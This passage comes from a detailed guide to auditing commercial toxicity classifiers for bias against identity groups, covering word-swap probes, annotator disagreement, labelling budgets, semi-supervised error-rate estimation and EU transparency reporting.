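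The choice of posts may partly explain the result. Annotators had labelled 97% of the real posts about Muslims as hateful, leaving only about 124 harmless pairs. The comparison term may also matter. Google's service may give a higher score to any mention of religion, as Fryer and colleagues suspected Perspective does, which would keep the gap between "Muslim" and "Christian" small.

### Which words caused the errors

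A third experiment in *Lost in Moderation* gives some support to the idea about religion. The researchers took texts that a service had misclassified, replaced different combinations of words with a placeholder and recorded how the score changed. The average change from replacing a word, taken over many combinations, is its Shapley value, which estimates how much the word contributed to the score.

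When a probe replaces "Muslim" with "Christian", the comparison term may itself raise the score. "Christians" was among the five words that contributed most to Google's false positives on HateXplain, and "Mormon" and "Hindu" were among the top five on ToxiGen. For OpenAI, the top five on ToxiGen included "gay", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". Harmless-sounding words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts pass.

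Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and recorded the likely cause of each. Descriptions of events or opinions made up 35% of Google's false positives, compared with 9% to 16% for the other services. Simple neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives and 6% of Perspective's. The two researchers also disagreed with some labels, judging about 7% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and about 11% of the supposed false negatives not to be.

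This method took over a million queries, and two of the services needed two weeks of continuous requests. An auditor without labels can try a smaller version by taking harmless probes that the classifier has flagged and removing one word at a time. This takes nine queries for "I'm deaf and the captions here are a joke". If the score falls from 0.74 to 0.50 without "deaf" and to 0.55 without "captions", then "captions" also needs testing in other sentences. Words can affect the score in combination, so a small change after removing one word doesn't rule out that word as a cause of the flag.

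### Why OpenAI's service came out both best and worst

Hartmann and colleagues found OpenAI's service the least biased of the five on paired probes. Achara and Chhabra, who compared the shares of comments flagged for different groups, found it the least fair of four. Its largest gap was 13.2 percentage points, between comments about straight people and comments about people of all other orientations. The gaps for gender, ethnicity and disability were 7.4, 5.1 and 3.3 points. The two studies differed in almost every important respect:

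| | Hartmann and colleagues | Achara and Chhabra |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Average difference in score within a pair | Difference in the share of texts flagged |
| Texts | Jigsaw's templates and HateXplain posts | Jigsaw's labelled comments and political comments from Reddit |
| Comparison | The same text with a different group term | Different texts about different groups |
| OpenAI model listed | text-moderation-001 | text-moderation-007 |
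| Other services | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Perspective | Clarifai, Google, Perspective |

The difference in measures alone could produce both results. Suppose 250 of 1,000 comments about gay people are toxic, and 120 of 1,000 about straight people. A perfect classifier never changes its answer within a valid pair, but its flag rates for the two groups differ by 13 points. A second classifier that also flags no harmless comments, but catches only 40% of the toxic ones, flags 100 and 48 comments. Its gap is 5.2 points, so it looks fairer by flag rates although it protects both groups less. Nobody has shown that this explains OpenAI's results, but because it could, neither study refutes the other.

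Running both tests on the same comments and the same model would have been the best way to settle the question, but OpenAI has retired both models. An auditor can avoid this confusion by measuring flag rates on real comments and then swapping the group terms in those comments. If the classifier flags comments about gay people 13 points more often, but replacing "gay" with "straight" lowers their flag rate by only 2 points, the other 11 points come from something else, which could be more abuse or other words that the classifier associates with gay people.

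### Checks that need no labels

The auditor rewords every template in four new ways before seeing any scores, and reviewers check the new versions like any other probe. For 30 templates and 28 terms, this adds 3,360 probes, which would take just over two minutes at OpenAI's 2024 rate limit. The auditor then calculates the result separately for each of the five sets of wordings. If "deaf" raises the average score by 0.05, 0.06, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.05 in the five sets, the phrasing hardly matters. If the results are 0.05, −0.01, 0.12, 0.00 and 0.03, reporting only the first would be misleading. The five versions of a template count as one template in the sample size.

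The auditor should **leave out one template at a time** and recompute the average, because a single sentence may account for most of the result. Suppose "deaf" raises the average score by 0.05 across 20 templates, but one template has an increase of 0.62 and the other 19 average 0.02. The outlier might be "My [group] neighbour never listens," which reviewers should have rejected because "deaf" turns it into a joke about deafness. Every template should have equal weight, however many probes it produces. The auditor should repeat the check with the identity terms, since a group's average may depend on one dated or insulting term.

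The auditor should compare harmless templates with harmless real comments, because a group's name often has a different effect in abusive texts. If the name changes the toxicity score by 0.02 in templates and 0.10 in real comments, the auditor should read the ten pairs with the largest changes to find out which contexts cause the larger effect. For a decision about one site, the result on that site's own comments should count for more, but templates still show whether the name has an effect when the sentence contains little else.

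Google's results show why one comparison is not enough. An auditor can compare "Muslim" with "Christian", with "French" and with no group term. Suppose a sentence scores 0.60 with either religion and 0.15 with "French" or no group term. The classifier is giving higher toxicity scores to mentions of religion, but comparing only "Muslim" with "Christian" would show no bias. Testing more pairs of religions would make that mistaken result look more certain.

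**Swapping words that should not matter**, as in the earlier swap of "French" for "tall", shows how much of a result is ordinary variation caused by wording, which differs between products. Achara and Chhabra machine-translated one sentence of each comment into German and back. Depending on the dataset, this changed the share of comments that OpenAI's service flagged by 4.7 to 5.7 percentage points, and the share that Perspective flagged by 1.3 to 2.6 points. More individual decisions may have changed, because new flags and lost flags cancel out in these figures.

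They also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the comments, which changed OpenAI's share by 20 to 32 points. But some of the rewrites were much milder than the originals. In one, the description of a woman changed from "nasty" to "fierce". They checked the rewrites of 200 harmful Jigsaw comments by hand and found that 19 had become harmless. A safer way to measure jitter is to change a single word that has nothing to do with the group or the insult, for example replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" or "town" with "city".

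Suppose a newspaper is choosing between two classifiers. The auditor takes 200 comments, replaces "French" with "deaf" in each, and then makes a separate version of the "French" comment with one incidental word changed:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips when "French" becomes "deaf" | 16 (8%) | 10 (5%) |
| Only the "deaf" version flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Only the "French" version flagged | 7 | 1 |
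| Flips when an incidental word changes | 14 (7%) | 2 (1%) |

The evidence of bias is stronger for B, although an auditor who saw only the first row would report that A is more biased. Nine of B's ten flips after the identity swap are against the comment that mentions deafness, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time. B's decision also rarely changes when an incidental word is swapped. A flips almost as often when Tuesday becomes Thursday as it does after the identity swap, and its identity-swap flips go in both directions. The newspaper may still not want A, since changing the day of the week would reverse A's decision on 7% of these comments.

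## When to pay for human labels, and how to make a few go far

Probes can show that a classifier reacts to the word "deaf", but not how many harmless comments about deafness the newspaper would lose by using it, or how much abuse of deaf people would stay up. Identical scores can come with very different error rates, as in the example of the two worlds, so somebody has to label a random sample of real comments.

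| | Probes | Labels on a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| What the result shows | Whether naming a group changes decisions, and how often the classifier flags texts written to be harmless | The base rate and both error rates for each group in real use |
| Cause of a gap | Fairly clear, because little else changes within a pair | Often unclear, because comments about different groups differ in many ways |
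| People's time | About 8 hours to review the set recommended earlier, plus the writing | About 51 hours for one error rate in eight groups |
| Speed | Days | Usually weeks, including recruitment and training |
| Repeating the audit | The same texts work for any classifier, unless its developer has trained on them | The same labels work for any classifier, until the site's comments change |
| Harm to people | Reviewers read a limited number of hostile texts | Annotators read whatever users post, including threats |
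| Users' privacy | Templates contain nobody's words, but swaps in real comments do | Annotators read real comments, and comparing groups of writers requires personal data |

Privacy can be a problem even without annotators. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, warn that sending large numbers of texts to a service may conflict with the duty under EU law to process no more personal data than necessary. An auditor can avoid this by using templates or by removing names and other personal details from real comments.

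### The price of an error rate

To estimate a rate near p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

number of texts = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating a false positive rate near 10% with a margin of error of 3 percentage points requires 385 non-toxic texts per group. Eight groups need 3,080 texts, and three annotators for each text make 9,240 judgements. At 20 seconds per judgement, the work takes about 51 hours and costs about $770 at $15 an hour, excluding recruitment and training.

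The auditor has to label more than 385 comments per group to get 385 harmless ones, because nobody knows in advance which are harmless. If one in ten is toxic, it takes about 428. The difference between two groups combines the uncertainty of both, so its margin of error is 4.2 points. Reducing that to 3 points takes 769 harmless comments from each group.

Estimating a false negative rate takes far more labels, because only toxic comments count towards it. If one comment in ten is toxic, finding 385 toxic ones means labelling 3,850 comments per group, and if one in a hundred is toxic, 38,500. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulated a classifier that caught 95% of the positive cases in one group and 90% in another. The smaller group made up a fifth of the data, and a fifth of the cases in each group were positive. Estimating the 5-point gap to within 1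 point took at least 96,000 labels.

### Spending more labels on flagged comments

An auditor can get much more out of a small budget by sampling flagged and unflagged comments separately. Suppose the newspaper has 10,000 comments about deafness and the classifier flags 1,000 of them. Annotators label 200 random comments from each set:

| | All comments | Labelled | Harmless among those labelled | Estimated harmless in total |
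|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 196 (98%) | 8,820 |

The estimated false positive rate is 600/9,420, or 6.4%, with a margin of about 0.7 points. If the auditor had drawn the 400 comments from the whole collection and counted errors, the margin would have been about 2.5 points. The separate samples give a smaller margin because the auditor already knows from the log how many comments the classifier flagged, and needs the labels only to estimate what share of them were harmless.

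The same sample gives a much less precise estimate of missed abuse. The classifier caught an estimated 400 toxic comments and missed an estimated 180, for a false negative rate of 31%. But the estimate of 180 comes from only four toxic comments among the 200 unflagged ones, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 53%.

This way of sampling also exposes annotators to more abuse. They would read 84 toxic comments here, compared with about 23 in an ordinary random sample of 400. The auditor should warn them beforehand, keep sessions short and let them skip comments without losing pay.

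### When annotators share the classifier's bias

An error rate calculated from labels is only as accurate as the labels. Suppose people write 1,000 harmless comments in a dialect and the classifier flags 100 of them as toxic, a false positive rate of 10%. If annotators who don't know the dialect label 80 of those 100 comments toxic too, the audit will find only 20 false positives among the 920 comments labelled harmless, or 2.2%. The audit misses most of the bias because the annotators share it.

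In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how much annotators' beliefs affect their ratings. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, then answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing.

Beliefs mattered most for the prejudiced posts. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts, with a correlation of −0.51 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Politically conservative people also found them less offensive (−0.37), while people who thought hate speech harmful found them more offensive (0.45). Race made less difference, with Black participants rating the posts 3.85 on average on a five-point scale and white participants 3.59.

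The effect was much weaker for posts in African American English. People with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09), but ratings of offensiveness showed no significant link with any of the beliefs. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found a somewhat clearer pattern, with conservative participants rating posts in the dialect as both more offensive and more racist.

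Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective's scores. On the prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study. The result is suggestive evidence that a classifier and some of its annotators can overlook the same prejudice.

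The participants gave their personal impressions, whereas annotators in an audit would follow the site's rules. Clear rules probably reduce the influence of beliefs, but Sap and colleagues point out that earlier research found bias against African American English even in datasets whose annotators had detailed definitions. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect, which is cheap to do, made them significantly less likely to label it offensive.

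Later research confirms that people disagree a great deal. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.27 in one large toxicity dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Annotators' demographics, especially their age, helped predict their ratings.

Probes also depend on the judgement of the people who write and review them. Those judgements are easier, though, and readers can check them because the auditor can publish the sentences. But keeping the judgements easy means leaving out many of the difficult comments that classifiers and people get wrong.

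### Whom to recruit, and what to do when they disagree

The auditor should recruit speakers of a dialect to label comments written in it. Recruiting by race is a poor substitute, because Black and white participants in the first study by Sap and colleagues did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English. When comments are about a group, some of the annotators should belong to that group. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, lists a toxicity dataset with separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group from the general US population. An audit can use the same design on a small scale by having two members of the group concerned and two of the site's moderators or regular users label each comment.

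Annotators' political views matter too. In their second study, Sap and colleagues had each post rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. They recommend reporting annotators' attitudes as well as their demographics, and show that one question per attitude can be enough. The answers are sensitive personal data, so answering should be voluntary and the auditor should publish only totals.

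The instructions should ask annotators whether a comment breaks the site's rules. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, explains that a single label makes sense when all annotators are meant to apply the same interpretation, but not when the dataset is intended to record a range of views. A newspaper needs one decision on each comment, but annotators may interpret a word like "disrespectful" in its rules differently, so the auditor should keep every individual judgement.

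Many datasets lose this information. According to the same survey, 48 datasets used a simple majority to resolve disagreements and nine left out the disputed texts. More than half included no information about who the annotators were. Discarding disputed comments is particularly harmful in a bias audit, because it tends to remove the dialect, irony and reclaimed words that are hardest for classifiers.

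A better approach is to calculate the error rate separately for each pool of annotators. Suppose the classifier flags 70 of 400 comments written in a dialect:

| | Speakers of the dialect | Other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled harmless | 380 | 350 |
| Flagged comments labelled harmless | 57 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 15.0% | 8.6% |

The auditor should report both rates and include some of the comments that account for the difference. The newspaper then has to decide whose reading its rules should follow, because no statistical method can settle that.

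### Calibrating the scores group by group

Several methods combine a few labels with many more unlabelled comments. They all use the labels to estimate how likely a comment with a given score is to be toxic, then apply those probabilities to the unlabelled comments. For example, if half of a group's 200 flagged comments and 2% of its 800 unflagged ones are toxic, about 884 of the 1,000 are harmless. The classifier has wrongly flagged 100 of those, so its false positive rate is 11.3%. The previous example, which used separate samples of flagged and unflagged comments, is a simple version of this.

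Ji and colleagues use the exact score and not only the flag. Their method needs the scores, the group each text belongs to, and labels for a random sample:

1. Fit a curve for each group that turns the classifier's score s into the probability that a text is toxic:

   probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−c − a log s + b log(1 − s)))

The labels determine a, b and c for each group's curve, which leaves the scores unchanged if a and b are 1 and c is 0. The auditor assumes that the groups' curves are variations on a common pattern, so a group with few labels can borrow information from the others. The curves give the probability that each decision on an unlabelled text is correct, and the auditor combines these probabilities with the labelled texts to estimate the difference between the groups. Repeating this for many plausible curves gives a range for the difference.

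The method can account for a score of 0.8 meaning an 80% chance of toxicity for comments about French people but a 40% chance for comments about deaf people. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, it ran in about 30 seconds on a desktop computer.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on census, credit, bank marketing and recidivism data, among others, but not on toxicity. With ten labels, its estimate of one classifier's accuracy gap between women and men in the census data was off by 5.1 points on average, compared with 19.7 for the labels alone. With 200 labels, the average error for the gap in catching positive cases was 4.3 points instead of 16.3. But for one gap between men and women in the German credit data, the method's estimate was off by 1.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the labels alone.

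The method's weakness is the fixed shape of the curve. If the true relationship between scores and toxicity has a different shape, extra labels can't remove the error, but they still narrow the method's uncertainty ranges. Ji and colleagues found that these ranges became too narrow as the number of labels grew.

### Filling in the missing labels

Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, measured this overconfidence by simulating groups whose scores didn't fit the curve. The 95% ranges from Ji and colleagues' method contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000. The method also underestimated the gap, so an auditor would have been confident that the classifier was fairer than it was.

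Their alternative, called Infairness, works as follows:

1. Have people label a random sample of texts.
2. Within each group, fit a regression that predicts the label from the score, the flag and anything else known about the text. For a newspaper, this could include the section in which a comment appeared and how many readers reported it.
3. Use the regression to give every unlabelled text a probability m of being toxic.
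4. Calculate the error rates from these probabilities. The false positive rate is the sum of 1 − m over the flagged texts, divided by the sum of 1 − m over all texts.

Including the flag in the regression protects against the problem with the fixed curve, because it makes the predictions match the labels on average among both the flagged and the unflagged texts in the sample. If the regression is otherwise wrong, the estimate is less precise, but it still gets close to the true value with enough labels.

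Gao and Gronsbell tested Infairness on medical data. In one audit, the classifier had to recognise depression from hospital discharge summaries, with labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Compared with using the labels alone, Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, which is equivalent to needing 43.5% fewer labels. If the gain were the same for toxicity in comments, which they did not test, the 385 texts per group would fall to about 218.

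The labels must come from a random sample, or from random samples within each group. A newspaper can't just use the comments its moderators have already judged, because moderators mostly see comments that readers reported or software flagged. Very small samples can also make the ranges too narrow. This happened with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, although using the labels alone was no better.

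### Using several classifiers at once

A newspaper choosing between products can run its comments through all of them, and the combination of scores says more than any one score. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use this in a method called SSME:

1. Collect every classifier's score for every comment, and labels for a few of the comments.
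2. Make a first guess about which unlabelled comments are toxic from the average of their scores.
3. Work out which combinations of scores are typical of toxic comments and which of harmless ones.
4. Use these patterns to revise the guesses, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. Comments with human labels keep them throughout.
5. Draw a label for each remaining comment according to its final probability, calculate the error rates, and average the results over many draws.

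The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled comments come from the same source. It works best when the classifiers are accurate and differ from each other, since a copy of another adds no information.

This is the only one of the three methods whose developers tested it on toxicity. They used seven classifiers and 1,000 unlabelled comments from Civil Comments, and compared several ways of estimating each classifier's accuracy. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

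| Method | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 5.95 | 4.03 | 2.43 |
| Bayesian calibration (Ji et al.) | 5.29 | 4.57 | 3.78 |
| Logistic regression on the scores | 5.03 | 2.88 | 1.90 |
| SSME | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.14 |

On toxicity, SSME cut the error by a factor of 2.5 with 20 labels. Across the five tasks in the main comparison and four measures of performance, it cut the error by an average factor of 5.1. But by 100 labels, most of its advantage on toxicity had gone, and ordinary logistic regression did better. With 50 or more labels, Bayesian calibration did worse than the labels alone.

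Even the error of 2.34 points could easily put the seven classifiers in the wrong order, because their true accuracies ranged only from 88.1% to 92.2%. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 11% of the comments were toxic and a program that never flagged anything would have been right 89% of the time.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested separate estimates for demographic groups only on hospital data, which is the bigger gap in the evidence for a bias audit. On that data, SSME reduced the error by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. Toxicity classifiers may be harder to evaluate, because they often share false associations. If all seven give high scores to harmless comments that contain "gay", SSME will probably treat those comments as toxic and count the bias as correct moderation. Twenty labelled comments would rarely include enough of this kind to prevent the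 mistake.

### Choosing which texts to query

*Audit Me If You Can* is about reducing the number of texts the auditor sends to the classifier, rather than the number that people must label. Its method, BAFA, starts from a pool of texts whose human labels and groups are already known. It estimates the difference between two groups in AUC, the ranking measure described earlier.

BAFA first sends a small, balanced set of texts to the classifier. It then trains two small language models to imitate the scores received so far, one with the largest gap between the groups that fits those scores and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two values. BAFA next sends the classifier the texts on which the two models disagree most, retrains both models, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

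Hartmann and colleagues tested this on about 50,000 comments from Civil Comments, using a model in which they had created a large gap of about 0.14 by reversing training labels. BAFA needed 144 queries on average to bring the error down to 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced by group and label needed 5,956. For an error of 0.05, the numbers were 80 and 452. They also tested a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, on short biographies, where the natural gap was much smaller. BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748, but it did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120. Its ranges were also less reliable than in the first test, probably because the imitations differed so much from the commercial model.

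For most toxicity audits, BAFA saves on queries, which are cheaper than labels. At OpenAI's 2024 rate limit, 5,956 queries to its free endpoint would have taken four minutes, whereas BAFA needs a graphics processor and repeated training. It also needs all the labels in advance, so it doesn't reduce the amount of annotation. It makes more sense for an auditor who already has a labelled dataset and wants to test an expensive guard model or a service with a strict query limit.

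### Labels from a language model

A language model can label 10,000 comments in an afternoon for very little money, without exposing anyone to abuse, but its labels will hide any weakness it shares with the classifier under audit. High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, all four models tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%, but, as described earlier, two of them missed hatred of women clearly more often than hatred of other groups.

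Taking a majority vote of several models won't reliably help. In the same study, all four models got the same sentence wrong 9.5 times more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. In many of these shared errors, the models labelled abuse of individuals as hate speech, which it isn't under the benchmark's definition. Giving the models that definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap for women either. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that language models' threshold for calling a comment hateful depends on which group the comment targets.

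People can correct these errors by labelling a random sample of the same comments. The best-known method is *prediction-powered inference*. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

estimate = λ × (model's average on the unlabelled texts) + (people's average on the sample) − λ × (model's average on the sample)

With λ set to 1, this method takes the model's answer and adds the average difference between people's labels and the model's. Suppose a large forum wants to know what share of its 20,000 flagged comments are harmless. A language model says 40%. People label a random sample of 200 and find 60% harmless, while the model calls 41% of the same 200 harmless. The corrected estimate of the share that are false positives is 40 + 60 − 41, or 59%, much higher than the model's 40%.

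*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains why this removes the model's bias. Because the sample is random, the model's average on it and its average on the other texts estimate the same quantity, so they cancel out and leave the human average. How much labour this saves depends on how often the model agrees with people:

| | Comments on which model and people disagree | Margin of the estimate |
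|---|---|---|
| People's 200 labels alone | – | ±6.8 points |
| Corrected with a poor model | 50 of 200 | ±6.4 points |
| Corrected with a good model | 10 of 200 | ±3.1 points |

With the good model, 200 human labels give about the same precision as 930 would alone, while the poor model adds almost nothing. A suitable λ between 0 and 1 gives less weight to a poor model, so the estimate can be at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. The gain on real toxicity data may be modest. Shanmugam and colleagues included a method built on this idea in their comparison, using the classifiers' own predictions. With 100 labels, its average error was 2.34 points, compared with 2.43 for the labels alone.

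Each group needs its own correction. If a model underrates abuse of women but is accurate for everyone else, a single average correction will leave most of that error in place. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that replacing the model's labels with human ones wherever those exist can still leave bias from the model's mistakes on all the other texts. The paper also describes a related method, *design-based supervised learning*, that lets the auditor sample some texts more heavily than others, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

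*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several free software packages for these corrections, including ppi_py for Python. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping a model's probabilities instead of only its final answers can reduce the number of human labels needed. The auditor should fix that number in advance, because adding labels until a gap looks significant makes false alarms more likely, and ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid when auditors check the result as they go.

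### Choosing by budget

Labels are worth buying only if they could change the decision. If a classifier flags 30% of plainly harmless sentences about deaf people, the newspaper can reject it without labelling any comments. Labels are more useful when the probes show no difference but users from one group keep complaining, or when flag rates on real comments differ between groups and word swaps don't explain why.

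Without human labels, the auditor relies on reviewed pairs and known-answer tests, and reports flag rates on real comments without calling them error rates. Labels from a language model can help the auditor find comments worth reading, but the auditor shouldn't publish error rates based on them without a human-labelled sample.

**With a few hundred labels,** the auditor should concentrate on false positives in one or two comparisons, chosen from the probe results and users' complaints. Comparing two groups takes 400 labels, covering 100 flagged and 100 unflagged comments from each. If the shares are like those in the newspaper example, this estimates each group's false positive rate to within about 1 point. Three annotators would need less than seven hours combined. Spreading the 400 labels over eight groups would leave only 25 flagged comments for each. Infairness is reasonable if the labels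 come from a random sample and someone can run the statistics, but the auditor should show the result from the labels alone next to it. Neither SSME nor Bayesian calibration has enough evidence behind it to settle a question about bias in toxicity scores.

**With several thousand labels,** most of the extra money should go on labelling unflagged comments to find abuse the classifier missed. In the newspaper example, raising the number of unflagged comments from 200 to 1,000 would narrow the range for the false negative rate from 11–53% to about 22–41%, if the share of toxic comments stayed the same. The auditor can narrow it further by sampling more heavily from unflagged comments that a language model labels toxic or that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for each comment's chance of selection. Some comments should still come from the lowest scores, where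 the classifier and the language model may both have missed the same insult.

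## Reporting the result, acting on it and repeating the audit

Here is how the newspaper's auditor might summarise a finding, with invented figures:

> Between 9 and 11 November 2026, the auditor sent 800 pairs of comments, made from 200 originals, to the classifier. Reviewers had judged both comments in each pair harmless under the newspaper's rules. Naming deaf people instead of French people raised the score by 0.06 on average (95% interval 0.04 to 0.08). At the newspaper's threshold of 0.7, the classifier flagged only one of the two comments in 72 pairs (9%), and in 65 of those it flagged the comment about deaf people. When the change was to an incidental word, it flagged only one comment in 1% of pairs. The audit did not test dialect or measure how many real comments the newspaper wrongly removes.

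Anyone who has the texts and scores can check these claims. The following claims go further than the evidence:

| Claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The classifier is biased against deaf people." | The pairs test comments that mention deafness. Deaf people also write comments that don't. |
| "The newspaper wrongly removes 9% of comments about deaf people." | The probes are not a random sample of those comments, and 7 of the 72 flips went the other way. |
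| "The classifier is fair," after an audit that found no gap | It may still miss abuse, flag a dialect too often or react to words like "captions". |
| "This service is less biased than that one." | The comparison needs the same probes, and thresholds that suit each service. |

### What to disclose

Readers need enough detail to repeat the audit or dispute it. The report should include:

- all the probes, with their seeds or templates and an explanation of how the auditor chose them
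- the pairs that reviewers rejected or found doubtful, with their reasons
- the model name requested, any version returned, the dates of the first and last query, and the text of any policy
- the threshold or thresholds used
- every group and term tested, including those that showed no difference
- who wrote and reviewed the probes, and who paid for the audit

Real comments are harder to publish because the people who wrote them never agreed to appear in an audit. The auditor can paraphrase the comments, but has to run the classifier on the paraphrases too, since new wording can change the score.

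### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report every year on the content they moderate. Services that use automated tools must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and "possible rate of error". Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. A newspaper should get legal advice on whether the duty covers its comment section.

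*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a template for these reports. For each moderation system, the provider enters the system's accuracy (the share of decisions that are correct), precision (the share of flagged content that breaks the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches). The provider must also explain how it calculated these figures and, where possible, describe how they vary between groups, such as demographic categories. For most services, the first full year under the template is 2026, and the reports are due by the end of February 2027.

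An audit without labels can't supply these figures, because they depend on which real posts break the rules. Known-answer tests can't supply them either, because the auditor decides how many of the probes are toxic. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic probes and 10% of harmless ones. With 100 toxic and 900 harmless probes, it flags 80 toxic and 90 harmless texts, for a precision of 47%. With 500 of each, the same classifier has a precision of 89%. A provider could still describe the probe results in the template's text fields, as long as it doesn't present the flip rate as an error rate.

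Successful appeals don't give an error rate either. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives the example of Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024. Successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the extra actions were mistakes. But not everyone appeals, and some groups appeal more readily than others, so a group that rarely appeals could lose many harmless posts and still have few successful appeals.

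The figures platforms publish need careful reading too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports eight large platforms made with the new template. For its moderation of users' content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92%, a precision of 86.35% and a recall of 0.15%. If all three figures describe the same posts, then about 10,800 in every million broke the rules, and the system caught about 16 of these and wrongly flagged about 3 others. The accuracy is high only because almost all the posts followed the rules.

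Very large platforms must also report these figures for each official EU language, which could show that a system works worse for some communities. Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages.

### What a site can do without retraining

A site that can't retrain its classifier can still change the text it sends, the threshold, and what happens after a flag. Four of its options leave the text alone:

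| Action | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold for all comments | Fewer harmless comments flagged | More abuse gets through, including abuse of the group the site wants to help |
| Have people review flagged comments that name a group | Moderators can rescue harmless comments | Those comments wait for a decision, and moderators may share the classifier's bias |
| Switch to another classifier | The gap between groups may be smaller | The site needs a new audit and a new threshold, and the new classifier may miss more abuse |
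| Stop removing comments automatically | Nobody loses a comment without a human decision | Moderators have to read every flagged comment, and abuse stays up if the site publishes comments before review |

The workload for moderators depends mainly on how many comments the classifier flags. If it flags 80 of every 1,000 comments and a moderator spends 20 seconds on each, reviewing them all takes about 27 minutes. If only eight of the 80 name a group, reviewing just those takes less than three minutes. But the shorter review would miss a wrongly flagged comment about captions that doesn't contain the word "deaf". Neither review will find abuse that the classifier failed to flag.

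When comparing a new classifier with the old one, the auditor should first find the threshold at which the new one flags the same share of the site's comments as the old one. Otherwise the new one may show fewer flips only because it flags very little. The auditor should then check both on hostile known-answer tests, because a classifier can flag the right number of comments but the wrong ones.

**Masking identity terms** before sending a text to the classifier, as Garg and colleagues did for their placeholder model, removes the score gap between the listed terms. In that model, the average difference between identity terms in the share of harmless comments passed also fell, from 8.4 to 3.9 percentage points. But the model caught fewer toxic comments, and the average difference in the share it caught rose from 8.2 to 11.4 points.

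Masking removes the difference between the two texts in an asymmetric pair, such as "black power" and "white power". The usual performance figures may not show this problem, since the masked model did about as well as the ordinary one on a general test set. Masking can also close a gap by raising the lower score, as it did for "Some people are straight".

A ready-made classifier may respond differently, because its developer probably didn't train it on the site's placeholder. The site should test masking on harmless and hostile probes before using it. It could also try an ordinary word such as "French" instead of the placeholder.

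Prabhakaran and colleagues suggested **averaging the scores of swapped versions** for people who can't retrain a model, but did not test the idea. The site makes a version of each comment for each group on a list, scores them all and uses the average. Suppose a harmless comment scores 0.85 with "deaf" and 0.55 with each of five other terms. The average is 0.60, so a site with a threshold of 0.7 would publish it.

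Suppose an insult relies on a stereotype about deaf people, and scores 0.90 with "deaf" but 0.20 with each of the other terms. Its average is 0.32, so the site would publish it too. Averaging also takes six queries per comment instead of one. And because every version of a comment gets the same average, swapping the listed terms can no longer reveal any bias. The auditor would need known-answer tests to find out how averaging changed the error rates.

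### Why separate thresholds need labels

A site could also set a higher threshold for comments that mention a particular group. In the earlier example of the two worlds, where the classifier flags 200 comments about group A and 100 about group B, the site could raise A's threshold until the classifier flags 100 comments about each group. The site would then publish 100 abusive comments if all 200 comments about A were toxic, or correct 100 mistakes if the 100 lowest-scoring ones were harmless. The scores are the same in both cases, so the site needs labels to tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues' method for setting separate thresholds therefore starts from labelled data.

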